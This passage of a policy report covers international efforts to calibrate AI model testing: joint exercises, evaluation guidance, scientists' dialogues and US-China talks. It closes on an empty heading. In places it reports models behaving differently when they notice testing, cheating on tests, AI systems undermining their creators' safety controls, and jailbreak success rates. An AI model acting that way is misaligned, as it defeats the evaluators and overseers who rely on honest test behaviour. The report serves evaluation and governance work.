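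AI models also change quickly, so an agreement on particular tasks and scores would soon be out of date. The rock under Semipalatinsk, by contrast, was the same in 1988 as in 1974, so the constants were still useful when they finally arrived. The Group of Scientific Experts is a better precedent here than the 1958 conference because it fixed a general design early and then updated the technology within it, moving from telex to satellite links.

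Calibration, however, is much easier for AI. Seismologists needed a nuclear explosion and had to rely on a rival to tell them its size. Two AI institutes can run their tests on identical copies of a harmless model as often as they like. They could also ask a third party to plant a known ability in the model, such as skill at an invented game that it shows only when given a password, and see which institute finds it. The planted ability would be the closest equivalent to an announced yield. The institutes should calibrate their tests before their governments negotiate any limit, because in 1974 the negotiators left calibration until after ratification, and neither happened for 14 years.

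## How far have governments already aligned their AI tests?

Friendly governments have begun calibrating their AI tests against one another. Through the Network, they have run three joint exercises and written a guide to one common kind of test. In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems and got different scores. They found the cause within weeks by reading each other's code. Progress since then has been slower, and the members have not yet agreed on most of the important tests for dangerous abilities.

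### From safety to measurement

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Russia are not members.

In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within the standards agency NIST. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that some members blocked a new name for the Network at a meeting in Canada that July, though all agreed to keep working together while their governments' approaches diverged. The Network changed its name in San Diego that December, becoming the International Network for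 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network's new name would suit talks with a rival, since two governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on what is safe. But the United States stayed in the network for other reasons. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the agency's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

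NIST was announcing a list of eight points of agreement, which members published that February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Testers should:

- have a clear objective;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
- check the quality of their work;
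- report each test separately;
- write headline findings that non-specialists can follow;
- state their uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few professional testers would object to any of this, but none of it would help two institutes find out why their scores differ. The questions the members left open are more informative: how much of their methods to publish, what to do first when money is short, how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, and how flexible a report template should be.

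### One maths test, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule). They knew two of the benchmarks were too easy for current models, but they wanted to learn about testing rather than to evaluate Llama.

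On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported initial scores of 89.9% from Singapore, 94.8% from Britain and 96.4% from the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to the limit on answer length, set in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the software that extracts the final number from the model's text. If the limit cuts off the reasoning too soon, or the software misses the final number, a model that can solve the problem gets no credit. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

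Britain's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The published margins match one standard error on the benchmark's 1,319 questions, so the remaining gap is about two standard errors. Singapore and the United States had used the same eight worked examples. If Britain used different ones, that might explain the gap.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Here the teams deliberately wrote their own instructions:

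| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed and tuned, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The same model scored more than nine points higher on reading when the Americans tested it. Nobody had made a mistake this time, so debugging could not close the gap.

The American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written its worked examples only in English. Members concluded that they needed each other's native speakers.

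### Ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which members carried out in the run-up to February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations. Others were jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model break its rules.

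Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, most clearly against jailbreaks. The Japanese team found that one type of attack succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English.

The most useful lesson was about marking answers, which testers often leave to a second AI model because reading thousands of them is slow. The AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the Japanese team's tables, human reviewers found 111 of 800 responses unacceptable, and the AI judge caught only 52 of those. It never rejected a response that the humans accepted. An institute that relied on the AI judge would therefore have reported less than half as many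 unacceptable responses as one that used human reviewers.

Translation and law also affected results. An English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, which sounds harmless. Canadian reviewers judged prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese from the viewpoint of immigrants living under Canadian law, and as a result some prompts no longer tested for misuse. These were small differences between friendly democracies. American and Chinese reviewers would presumably disagree much more about which answers are acceptable, so rivals would do better to start with tasks that have a definite right answer.

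### Agents

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, members tested agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report two separate strands of work in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. These figures, which look alarming next to those from the second exercise, count incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour, because a model also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. In English that happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks. The Canadian team saw the opposite problem in Farsi, where agents often began a harmful task but could not use the tools well enough to finish it. The team expected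 the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

The two AI judges did worse than before, disagreeing with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

Britain led the strand on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers ran two downloadable models (E and F in the report) on two sets of puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The testers agreed on a basic set-up with ten attempts at each puzzle, and each team then varied something, such as the model's instructions, its tools or the randomness of its output (the "temperature"). Most of these changes had little effect. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, with Model E solving roughly two-thirds of Intercode but only a tenth of Cybench.

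The transcripts showed faults in the test itself. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the model was told to open, and four of the ten attempts failed because of it. Signs of trouble with the test computer appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Some of the affected puzzles were still solvable, but the published scores probably understate what the models could do.

The write-up also contradicts itself about how temperature affected the models. In their statistical analysis, Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F hardly changed. The detailed data support this, with Model E's average score on Intercode falling by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. But in their summary of findings, they say Model F did worse, and UK AISI repeated this on its website, so a foreign government that read only the summary would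 adjust the wrong model.

### Who took part, and what came later

The United States is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* puts the number of countries at ten, but both reports list the same nine members. The change of administration in January 2025 may explain the US absence from the second exercise. But the United States didn't leave the group. It attended the July 2025 meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the hacking testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

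We also learn less from the later exercises than from the first about whether separate institutes get the same score. Singapore ran most of the tests in the second exercise and in its strand of the third, while other members translated tasks and marked the answers. This division of labour was sensible, but it left few independent scores to compare.

A smaller exercise between Singapore and South Korea came closer. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) reports the results of a joint test of whether agents leak private data while doing ordinary office work. The two countries' institutes ran the same 12 tasks, each with its own testing software. There is no sign of a fourth Network-wide exercise.

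### When is a gap between two scores real?

Suppose two institutes each draw 200 tasks at random from a large pool and test one model. One reports 42% and the other 51%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{200} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{200}} \approx 0.050,$$

or five percentage points. The gap of nine points is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. Two institutes with identical methods would differ by at least that much about one time in 14, so the gap may be pure luck.

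If each institute had drawn 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the same gap would be about four standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 20,000 comparisons, so the institutes could be confident that they had done something differently.

A thousand good hacking tasks would be very expensive, but the institutes could learn almost as much by using the same 200. Suppose the totals are still 42% and 51%, and that 26 tasks are solved only in the second institute's run and 8 only in the first's. If the runs differed only by luck, those 34 tasks should split about evenly, but a split of 26 to 8 is about three standard errors from even. Sharing tasks does, however, make them easier to leak.

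Once the institutes know the gap is real, they have to find the cause. The joint exercises suggest where to look:

- *Instructions.* The British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 were 9.4 points apart, which is slightly more than the gap in this example.
- *Attempts.* An institute that scores 42% has 116 unsolved tasks. If it allows a second attempt and the model solves 18 of them, the score becomes 51%. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others.
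- *Tools.* In the hacking tests, Model E did noticeably worse without the tool for typing commands, while Model F lost little. A missing program or a blocked internet connection can have the same effect without anyone intending it.
- *Marking.* Two institutes can collect identical answers and still report different scores if one uses an AI judge and the other uses people.

A rival government that saw only the two scores could easily suspect one of the institutes of being dishonest or careless, though none of these differences means that either was.

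### What the guidance asks of testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its first guidance, *Best Practice*, when members met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as help for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. The guidance covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers, and assumes that testers use existing questions. It relies heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to the same kind of test, and refers readers to it for much of the detail. So the United States has strongly influenced the common method despite missing two of the three exercises.

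The guidance follows the order in which a tester would work:

1. *Objective.* Testers write down why they are testing, for instance to judge whether a model could help criminals attack hospital computers.
2. *Construct.* They define the exact ability they want to measure, such as knowledge of common software flaws, and explain why their questions measure that and not something else.
3. *Benchmark.* They survey the available question sets and read some of the questions. They reject sets that are too easy or too hard to separate the models, and check whether a model may have trained on the answers.
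4. *Protocol.* They decide which questions to use, how to word them, how to query the model and how to score it. The scoring has to be the same for every model, but the wording may vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
5. *Elicitation.* They experiment with instructions and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure.
6. *Running.* They start with small trial runs, label each version of their code, and keep full logs along with the model version, the provider and every setting.
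7. *Debugging.* They read transcripts, especially of failures. They look for unintended refusals, for cheating, such as finding the answers online, and for signs that the model has noticed it is being tested.

Elicitation is the hardest of these steps to standardise. The guidance tells testers to divide their questions into three groups. They use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, and 70–80% of the total to test different instructions and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% hidden until the end and base the published score only on those, because a score from the earlier questions might reflect instructions that happen to suit them and overstate what the model can do. Testers should also record every variation they tried, including the ones they dropped.

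Testers have to choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, because more reasoning usually raises the score and the cost. They have to say whether the developer's safeguards were on. They also need to know who hosted the model, since some companies run a compressed copy that performs worse.

The three-way split makes institutes' scores harder to compare because it leaves fewer questions for the published score. If an institute has 200 questions and holds back a quarter, it bases that score on 50. A score near 45% then has a standard error of about seven points, and the difference between two such institutes' scores has a standard error of about ten. The nine-point gap in the example could easily be due to chance. With Cybench's 40 puzzles, the hidden group would contain between eight and twelve. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that testers with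 many questions can use a smaller share for tuning, but tests of dangerous abilities tend to have few questions.

Institutes' results are easier to compare when they all use the same instructions, but finding the limit of a dangerous ability calls for each institute to try everything it can think of. Under the guidance, testers choose between these approaches according to the purpose of the test. That is probably right, though scores for the most dangerous abilities will still depend on the testers' skill.

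### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excludes several kinds of test from its guidance, as well as the interpretation of results. Here is how the guidance compares with what a government might want to know about a new model:

| Question | What would answer it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have dangerous knowledge? | Automated questions | Yes |
| Can it break into a network by itself? | Agent test | No, though much of the advice applies |
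| Would it do harm without being asked? | Propensity test | No |
| Can a user get round its safeguards? | Safeguard test | No |
| Does it help a novice more than an internet search would? | Human uplift study | No |
| Can it do specialised work at a professional level? | Expert assessment | No |
| Is the result bad enough to delay a release? | Interpretation of results | No |

The guidance deals mostly with what a model can do, and only as measured by question-and-answer tests. Such tests help rule out danger, since a model that knows nothing about software flaws is unlikely to help a hacker much. But the strongest models now do so well on many knowledge tests that evaluators learn little from a high score. For these models, governments mainly need to know what an agent can do with the knowledge and whether the safeguards hold.

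Still, general good testing habits, such as keeping logs, hiding the final questions and reporting uncertainty, apply to nearly every test in the table. Starting with the easiest kind of test was also reasonable, and members named agents as their next subject in Seoul. But the guidance is only a starting point for testing dangerous abilities.

Leaving out the interpretation of test results may cause the most trouble between governments. Two institutes could agree that a model scores 51% on a hacking test while their governments disagree about whether that score is a reason to stop the model's release.

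### How far up the steps?

The members have nearly completed the first of the five steps from separate national tests to a shared norm, which is a shared vocabulary. The guidance has a glossary, but in it the Network warns that other testers use "benchmark" for what it calls an "evaluation". NIST's draft also uses a different term for capability elicitation, "performance optimisation".

Governments have partly taken the second step, shared protocols. They ran common protocols in the exercises, but the guidance covers how to design a protocol and doesn't include one that every member will use. For the third step, comparable results, the best public evidence is still the 2024 school maths test.

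The exercises and the guidance don't require members to accept one another's results, or to test at all. European law could bring members closer to accepting one another's results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for tests that others can reproduce, and regulators deciding what counts as reproducible might turn to a method that ten members already endorse.

It took friendly governments 20 months to get from their first meeting to a guide to the simplest kind of test. Rivals might well need longer, although the technical work can be quick. The three institutes in the first exercise ran their tests, found the error and published the results within about two months. Much of the remaining time went on organising ten members while two of the leading ones were changing their policies. Two rivals would have fewer people to consult, and they could start from documents that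 are already public. China also has its own testing programme, so its experts already have experience.

The members had little reason to cheat, an advantage that rivals would lack. They tested models that were already public, usually hid which model got which score, and made no decisions about any company's product. Rivals could and should copy these arrangements for a first exercise, but the results would not show whether either side would report honestly on a model it cared about.

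The method of resolving disagreements would also be harder to copy. The three institutes settled their disagreement over the maths test by sharing their code and logs. American and Chinese testers could probably do the same for school maths on a downloadable model. But the logs of a serious hacking test would show how the model broke in and how the testers got it to do so, and neither government would want to share that.

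## What have meetings of scientists outside government produced on AI safety?

China does not belong to the Network, so its testers have not taken part in the joint exercises. Since October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met through several channels that governments sometimes host but do not use to state official positions. The scientists have produced five joint statements, two editions of a research agenda and several international reports on the evidence. None of these documents describes a test that Chinese and Western scientists ran together.

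### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. A small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, runs the meetings. It began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The organisers say in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Its known funders are American foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

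Most participants are academics, and a few are former officials, such as Fu Ying, once a Chinese vice foreign minister. Some participants work for AI companies. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the second statement, and a researcher at Anthropic signed the third and fourth. But IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek among the signatories for the first four meetings.

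The statements have become more specific about testing:

- *Near Oxford, October 2023.* The scientists asked for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.
- *Beijing, March 2024.* They proposed "red lines". Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
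- *Venice, September 2024.* Developers should have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross such lines. Countries could close their markets to those who ignored global standards, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.
- *Shanghai, July 2025.* Governments should require safety tests, and monitoring both before and after release. An international body should coordinate standards and ways of verifying the red lines.
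- *London, April 2026.* Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They should fix these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to the bilingual text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Leading AI countries should also build their own capacity to test for hacking and for help with biological weapons.

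In the London statement, the scientists gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The scientists did not specify tasks, scoring rules or thresholds, so two institutes that wanted to follow their advice would still have to design the tests. The statements mostly concern the last step towards a shared norm, which is an expectation that every state tests, and contain little about how to make the results comparable.

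### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government runs a larger meeting with a more technical agenda. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority argues in *International Scientific Exchange* that countries need to cooperate to make the best use of limited resources. The first meeting, in April 2025, produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities reflecting the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. The second, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had participants from 13 countries and produced a new edition of the Consensus.

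This meeting includes many of the companies missing from IDAIS. Contributors to the 2026 edition came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and from a Chinese state research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The contributor list includes nobody from the American institute, CAISI.

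The contributors acknowledge that a clean test result cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The testing organisation Apollo Research found this behaviour in one of Anthropic's Claude models and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about how well the model was aligned.

They also say what testers should report: the version of the system, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. The last item goes further than the Network's guidance, which leaves out interpretation. If a Chinese and an American institute both published their assumptions, each could at least see whether they disagreed about how the model behaves or about how dangerous that behaviour is.

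The Singapore Consensus bases its approach to sharing between competitors on an "area of mutual interest", meaning research or information that developers can share with little risk to themselves, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk, certain evaluations, and incident reports. The contributors compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could cover much of capability elicitation. The comparison is also somewhat generous to AI companies, because official investigators, not the manufacturers, publish much of what the aviation industry learns from crashes.

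On the day the 2026 exchange opened, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes the scheme as the first of its kind in Asia. Singapore must have prepared it before the scientists arrived, so the meeting was probably a convenient occasion to announce it. The contributors doubt that better science is the main thing missing, and say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had used them.

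### Reports that governments asked for

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and the British government publishes. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

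The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) deals with disagreement partly through a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government that supported it, though the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. An expert who loses an argument can therefore stay involved, and a government can nominate someone without endorsing the conclusions. This makes it easier for rivals to take part, but also means nobody can cite the report as evidence of what China or Britain thinks about testing. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) observed that the first, interim edition was apparently written by consensus, was open about uncertainty and did not impose a single definition of safety.

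China backed the 2026 report but the United States declined to, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) in the newsletter Equitable Futures. If so, the report lacked the support of the government whose companies build the strongest models.

The United Nations has its own scientific panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies (CADE, 2026). Bengio co-chairs this panel too. In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). According to Mila, the institute Bengio founded, the co-chairs describe the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those whose countries develop no AI. The panel's next report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

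The panel presented its first findings to governments in Geneva that July. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use or govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about adoption and growth. A baseline of evidence will not by itself change those priorities, though poorer countries might support shared tests if richer countries taught them to run the tests.

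### How to run a meeting between rivals

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide to unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, drawing on comparable past events and studies of track 2 diplomacy. Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, and the guide appeared on the day of the first IDAIS meeting, so it partly describes what the organisers hoped to do.

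Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who want to solve the problem and will follow the rules, and to include other countries so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two sides. Organisers also have to decide how many participants to replace each time. Bringing in new people spreads contacts more widely but gives participants less chance to get to know each other well. Guest and colleagues think the right balance varies from case to case.

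During the meeting, a facilitator should point out when people are talking past each other and supply technical findings that some of them may not know. If the group gets stuck, the facilitator can split it into working groups, which may find a position that everyone can accept. Participants should treat the event as a joint investigation, not a negotiation. Afterwards, they can describe the discussion but not reveal who said what. Organisers may publish a summary and may keep some names secret.

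Guest and colleagues recommend translators and shared glossaries, and the London statement shows why. In English, the scientists say that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English version also defines "non-state actors" as non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacked for a government would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. Both differences are probably translation errors, but in an agreement on incident warnings, the difference in definitions could determine whether a state had to report an attack.

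Guest and colleagues also warn in their guide that technical knowledge could leak, which could help a rival, speed up AI development generally, or make employers unwilling to let staff attend. They suggest banning technical specifics, choosing participants who will respect the ban, and keeping the discussion conceptual.

This advice suits a meeting that aims to produce a statement, but it rules out the details needed to compare tests, such as the code that members of the Network exchanged to explain their maths scores. A joint test would need a narrower ban, covering the companies' best models and methods but not the tasks and software the two sides had agreed to use.

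The organisers of IDAIS have followed only part of the guide by Guest and colleagues. They invite people from several countries and publish what the group agrees. But they have held two of their five meetings in China and none in the United States, although Guest and colleagues recommend fairly neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland. They also recommend non-partisan funding, but the Packard Foundation lists its 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", which officials in Beijing may not see as non-partisan.

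### From a statement to a policy

The organisers' theory is that scientists from rival countries first agree that a danger is real, which shows each side that the other's experts are worried too. This matters because a government may avoid safety measures if it expects its rival to do nothing. The scientists then take the shared view home to officials and companies, who may act on it.

The dialogues' access to officials is better documented in China than in the United States. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice the scientists met a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers' account of the first four meetings mentions no comparable session with senior American officials.

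The idea of red lines spread widely but did not become policy. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding global limits by 2026, including a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. With 2026 nearly over, governments have adopted no such rules. Meanwhile, developers have crossed at least one of the red lines scientists set in Beijing. The scientists wrote in London that some AI systems can now carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks, the kind of system they had wanted to ban two years earlier.

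The London statement asks for testing, delayed releases and identity checks on users, and does not mention red lines. Its demands are more realistic than red lines now that such models exist. A month later, the Singapore Consensus listed "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as something researchers still had to define. Governments would have struggled to enforce such limits before researchers knew how to measure them.

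Testing before release has made more progress, though it is hard to say why. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before releasing them, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The dialogue may have helped, but the British and South Korean governments organised the pledge, and Zhipu, a young company, also had commercial reasons to appear beside OpenAI and Google.

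Chinese leaders have also used similar language. In a 2026 speech included in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi called for early warning systems and constant refinement of measures against loss of control. The security paragraph of Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and human control, but not for testing before release.

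The timing is a reason to be cautious about crediting the dialogues. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, 13 days before the first IDAIS meeting, and the initiative already called for human control and for testing based on levels of risk. Chinese leaders also hear from other scientists. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He signed none of the first four statements. The dialogues may have strengthened views that Chinese officials already held, but the documents do not show that they changed a policy in either country.

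Part of the problem may be that nobody has the job of turning evidence into policy options for ministers. Bengio and another speaker made this point at a session described in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, and proposed that scientists set out possible policies without choosing between them. For testing, the options might include a shared vocabulary, a joint exercise on a public model, or a law requiring tests. Scientists could list the cost of each option and what it would reveal to a rival.

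### Reasons for doubt

An obvious complaint is that the same people keep agreeing with each other. Of the 24 signatories at the second IDAIS meeting, 11 had signed before, as had 17 of 32 at the third and 21 of 32 at the fourth. Seven people signed all four statements. At least eight of the 14 members of the Singapore Consensus's steering committee had also signed an IDAIS statement. Bengio has a leading role in all four channels.

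Guest and colleagues can reply that repeated contact builds trust, as it did between the American and Russian weapons laboratories. The newcomers in Shanghai also included two CAICT staff members who chair working groups in China's AI industry alliance. They may have more influence on Chinese testing practice than another famous professor would. But the overlap in participants makes agreement between the four channels less impressive, because that agreement partly reflects the same people repeating their views.

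Participants may also hold back. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, which may limit what they can say. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position. Americans also have reason to be cautious, because critics may accuse them of helping an adversary. In London, the scientists wrote about attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals but avoided hacking by states, which the two governments accuse each other of.

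The statements still have some substance. In Shanghai, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that some AI systems already try to undermine their creators' safety controls, a claim that Chinese AI companies are unlikely to welcome. Participants can also speak more freely in private, so they probably discuss more than the published text shows. But outsiders cannot check this, and confidentiality makes it easy for organisers to claim successes without showing evidence.

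The most serious doubt is that scientists and officials give up very little by supporting an agreement in a signed statement or informal conversation. Chatham House, which favours these meetings, cautions that politicians can co-opt independent experts, reframe their findings or blame them. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The experts rated researchers among the most trustworthy participants in AI governance but thought researchers lacked the power to shape its results.

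The organisers' best argument for the statements is that they prepare for more demanding work. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the five meetings had produced some of that work. Unlike the Cold War seismologists, the AI scientists have no mandate from their governments, but several run laboratories. If a laboratory in Beijing and one in Montreal tested the same downloadable model and published both scores, they would have to explain any difference in public, which none of the statements has required anyone to do.

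## What have the United States and China agreed about AI testing, and what divides them?

The United States and China have agreed to hold official talks about AI, and the lead American negotiator has said he expects the talks to cover testing, but the two countries have not agreed on a test. Their officials first met about AI in 2024, let the talks lapse, and resumed them in September 2026. Unlike the scientists in the unofficial dialogues, these officials can commit their governments, but published accounts name nobody among them who tests AI models.

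### Geneva and the two years after it

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to a chronology from Fudan University. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

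The meeting went badly. The Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and soon turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the failure on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes it to generalists on both sides. The job titles of the two American leads fit the second account better, though the leads may have brought specialists. Both accounts support sending people who know how to test models along with people who can make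 decisions.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of June 2026, Asia Society considered this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Each government could now imagine criminals using such a model against its banks and power stations.

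### From Beijing to New York

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and still had not made one in June, according to Asia Society.

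Unofficial contacts helped prepare the talks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Laurie Chen, 2026) reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Officials and private experts also discussed AI guardrails at a semi-official meeting in Beijing in late August. The account of Mundie's role relies on an anonymous source, but it is better evidence that unofficial talks help official ones than anything in the published record of the scientists' dialogues.

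Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行* (2026) names one other senior participant in the trade talks, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

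Earlier that month, one of Chen's sources had said the two governments' science chiefs, Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun, might attend. The accounts of the session do not mention them or anyone from a testing body. That is weak evidence that no testers went, because news reports rarely name the staff who accompany a minister.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

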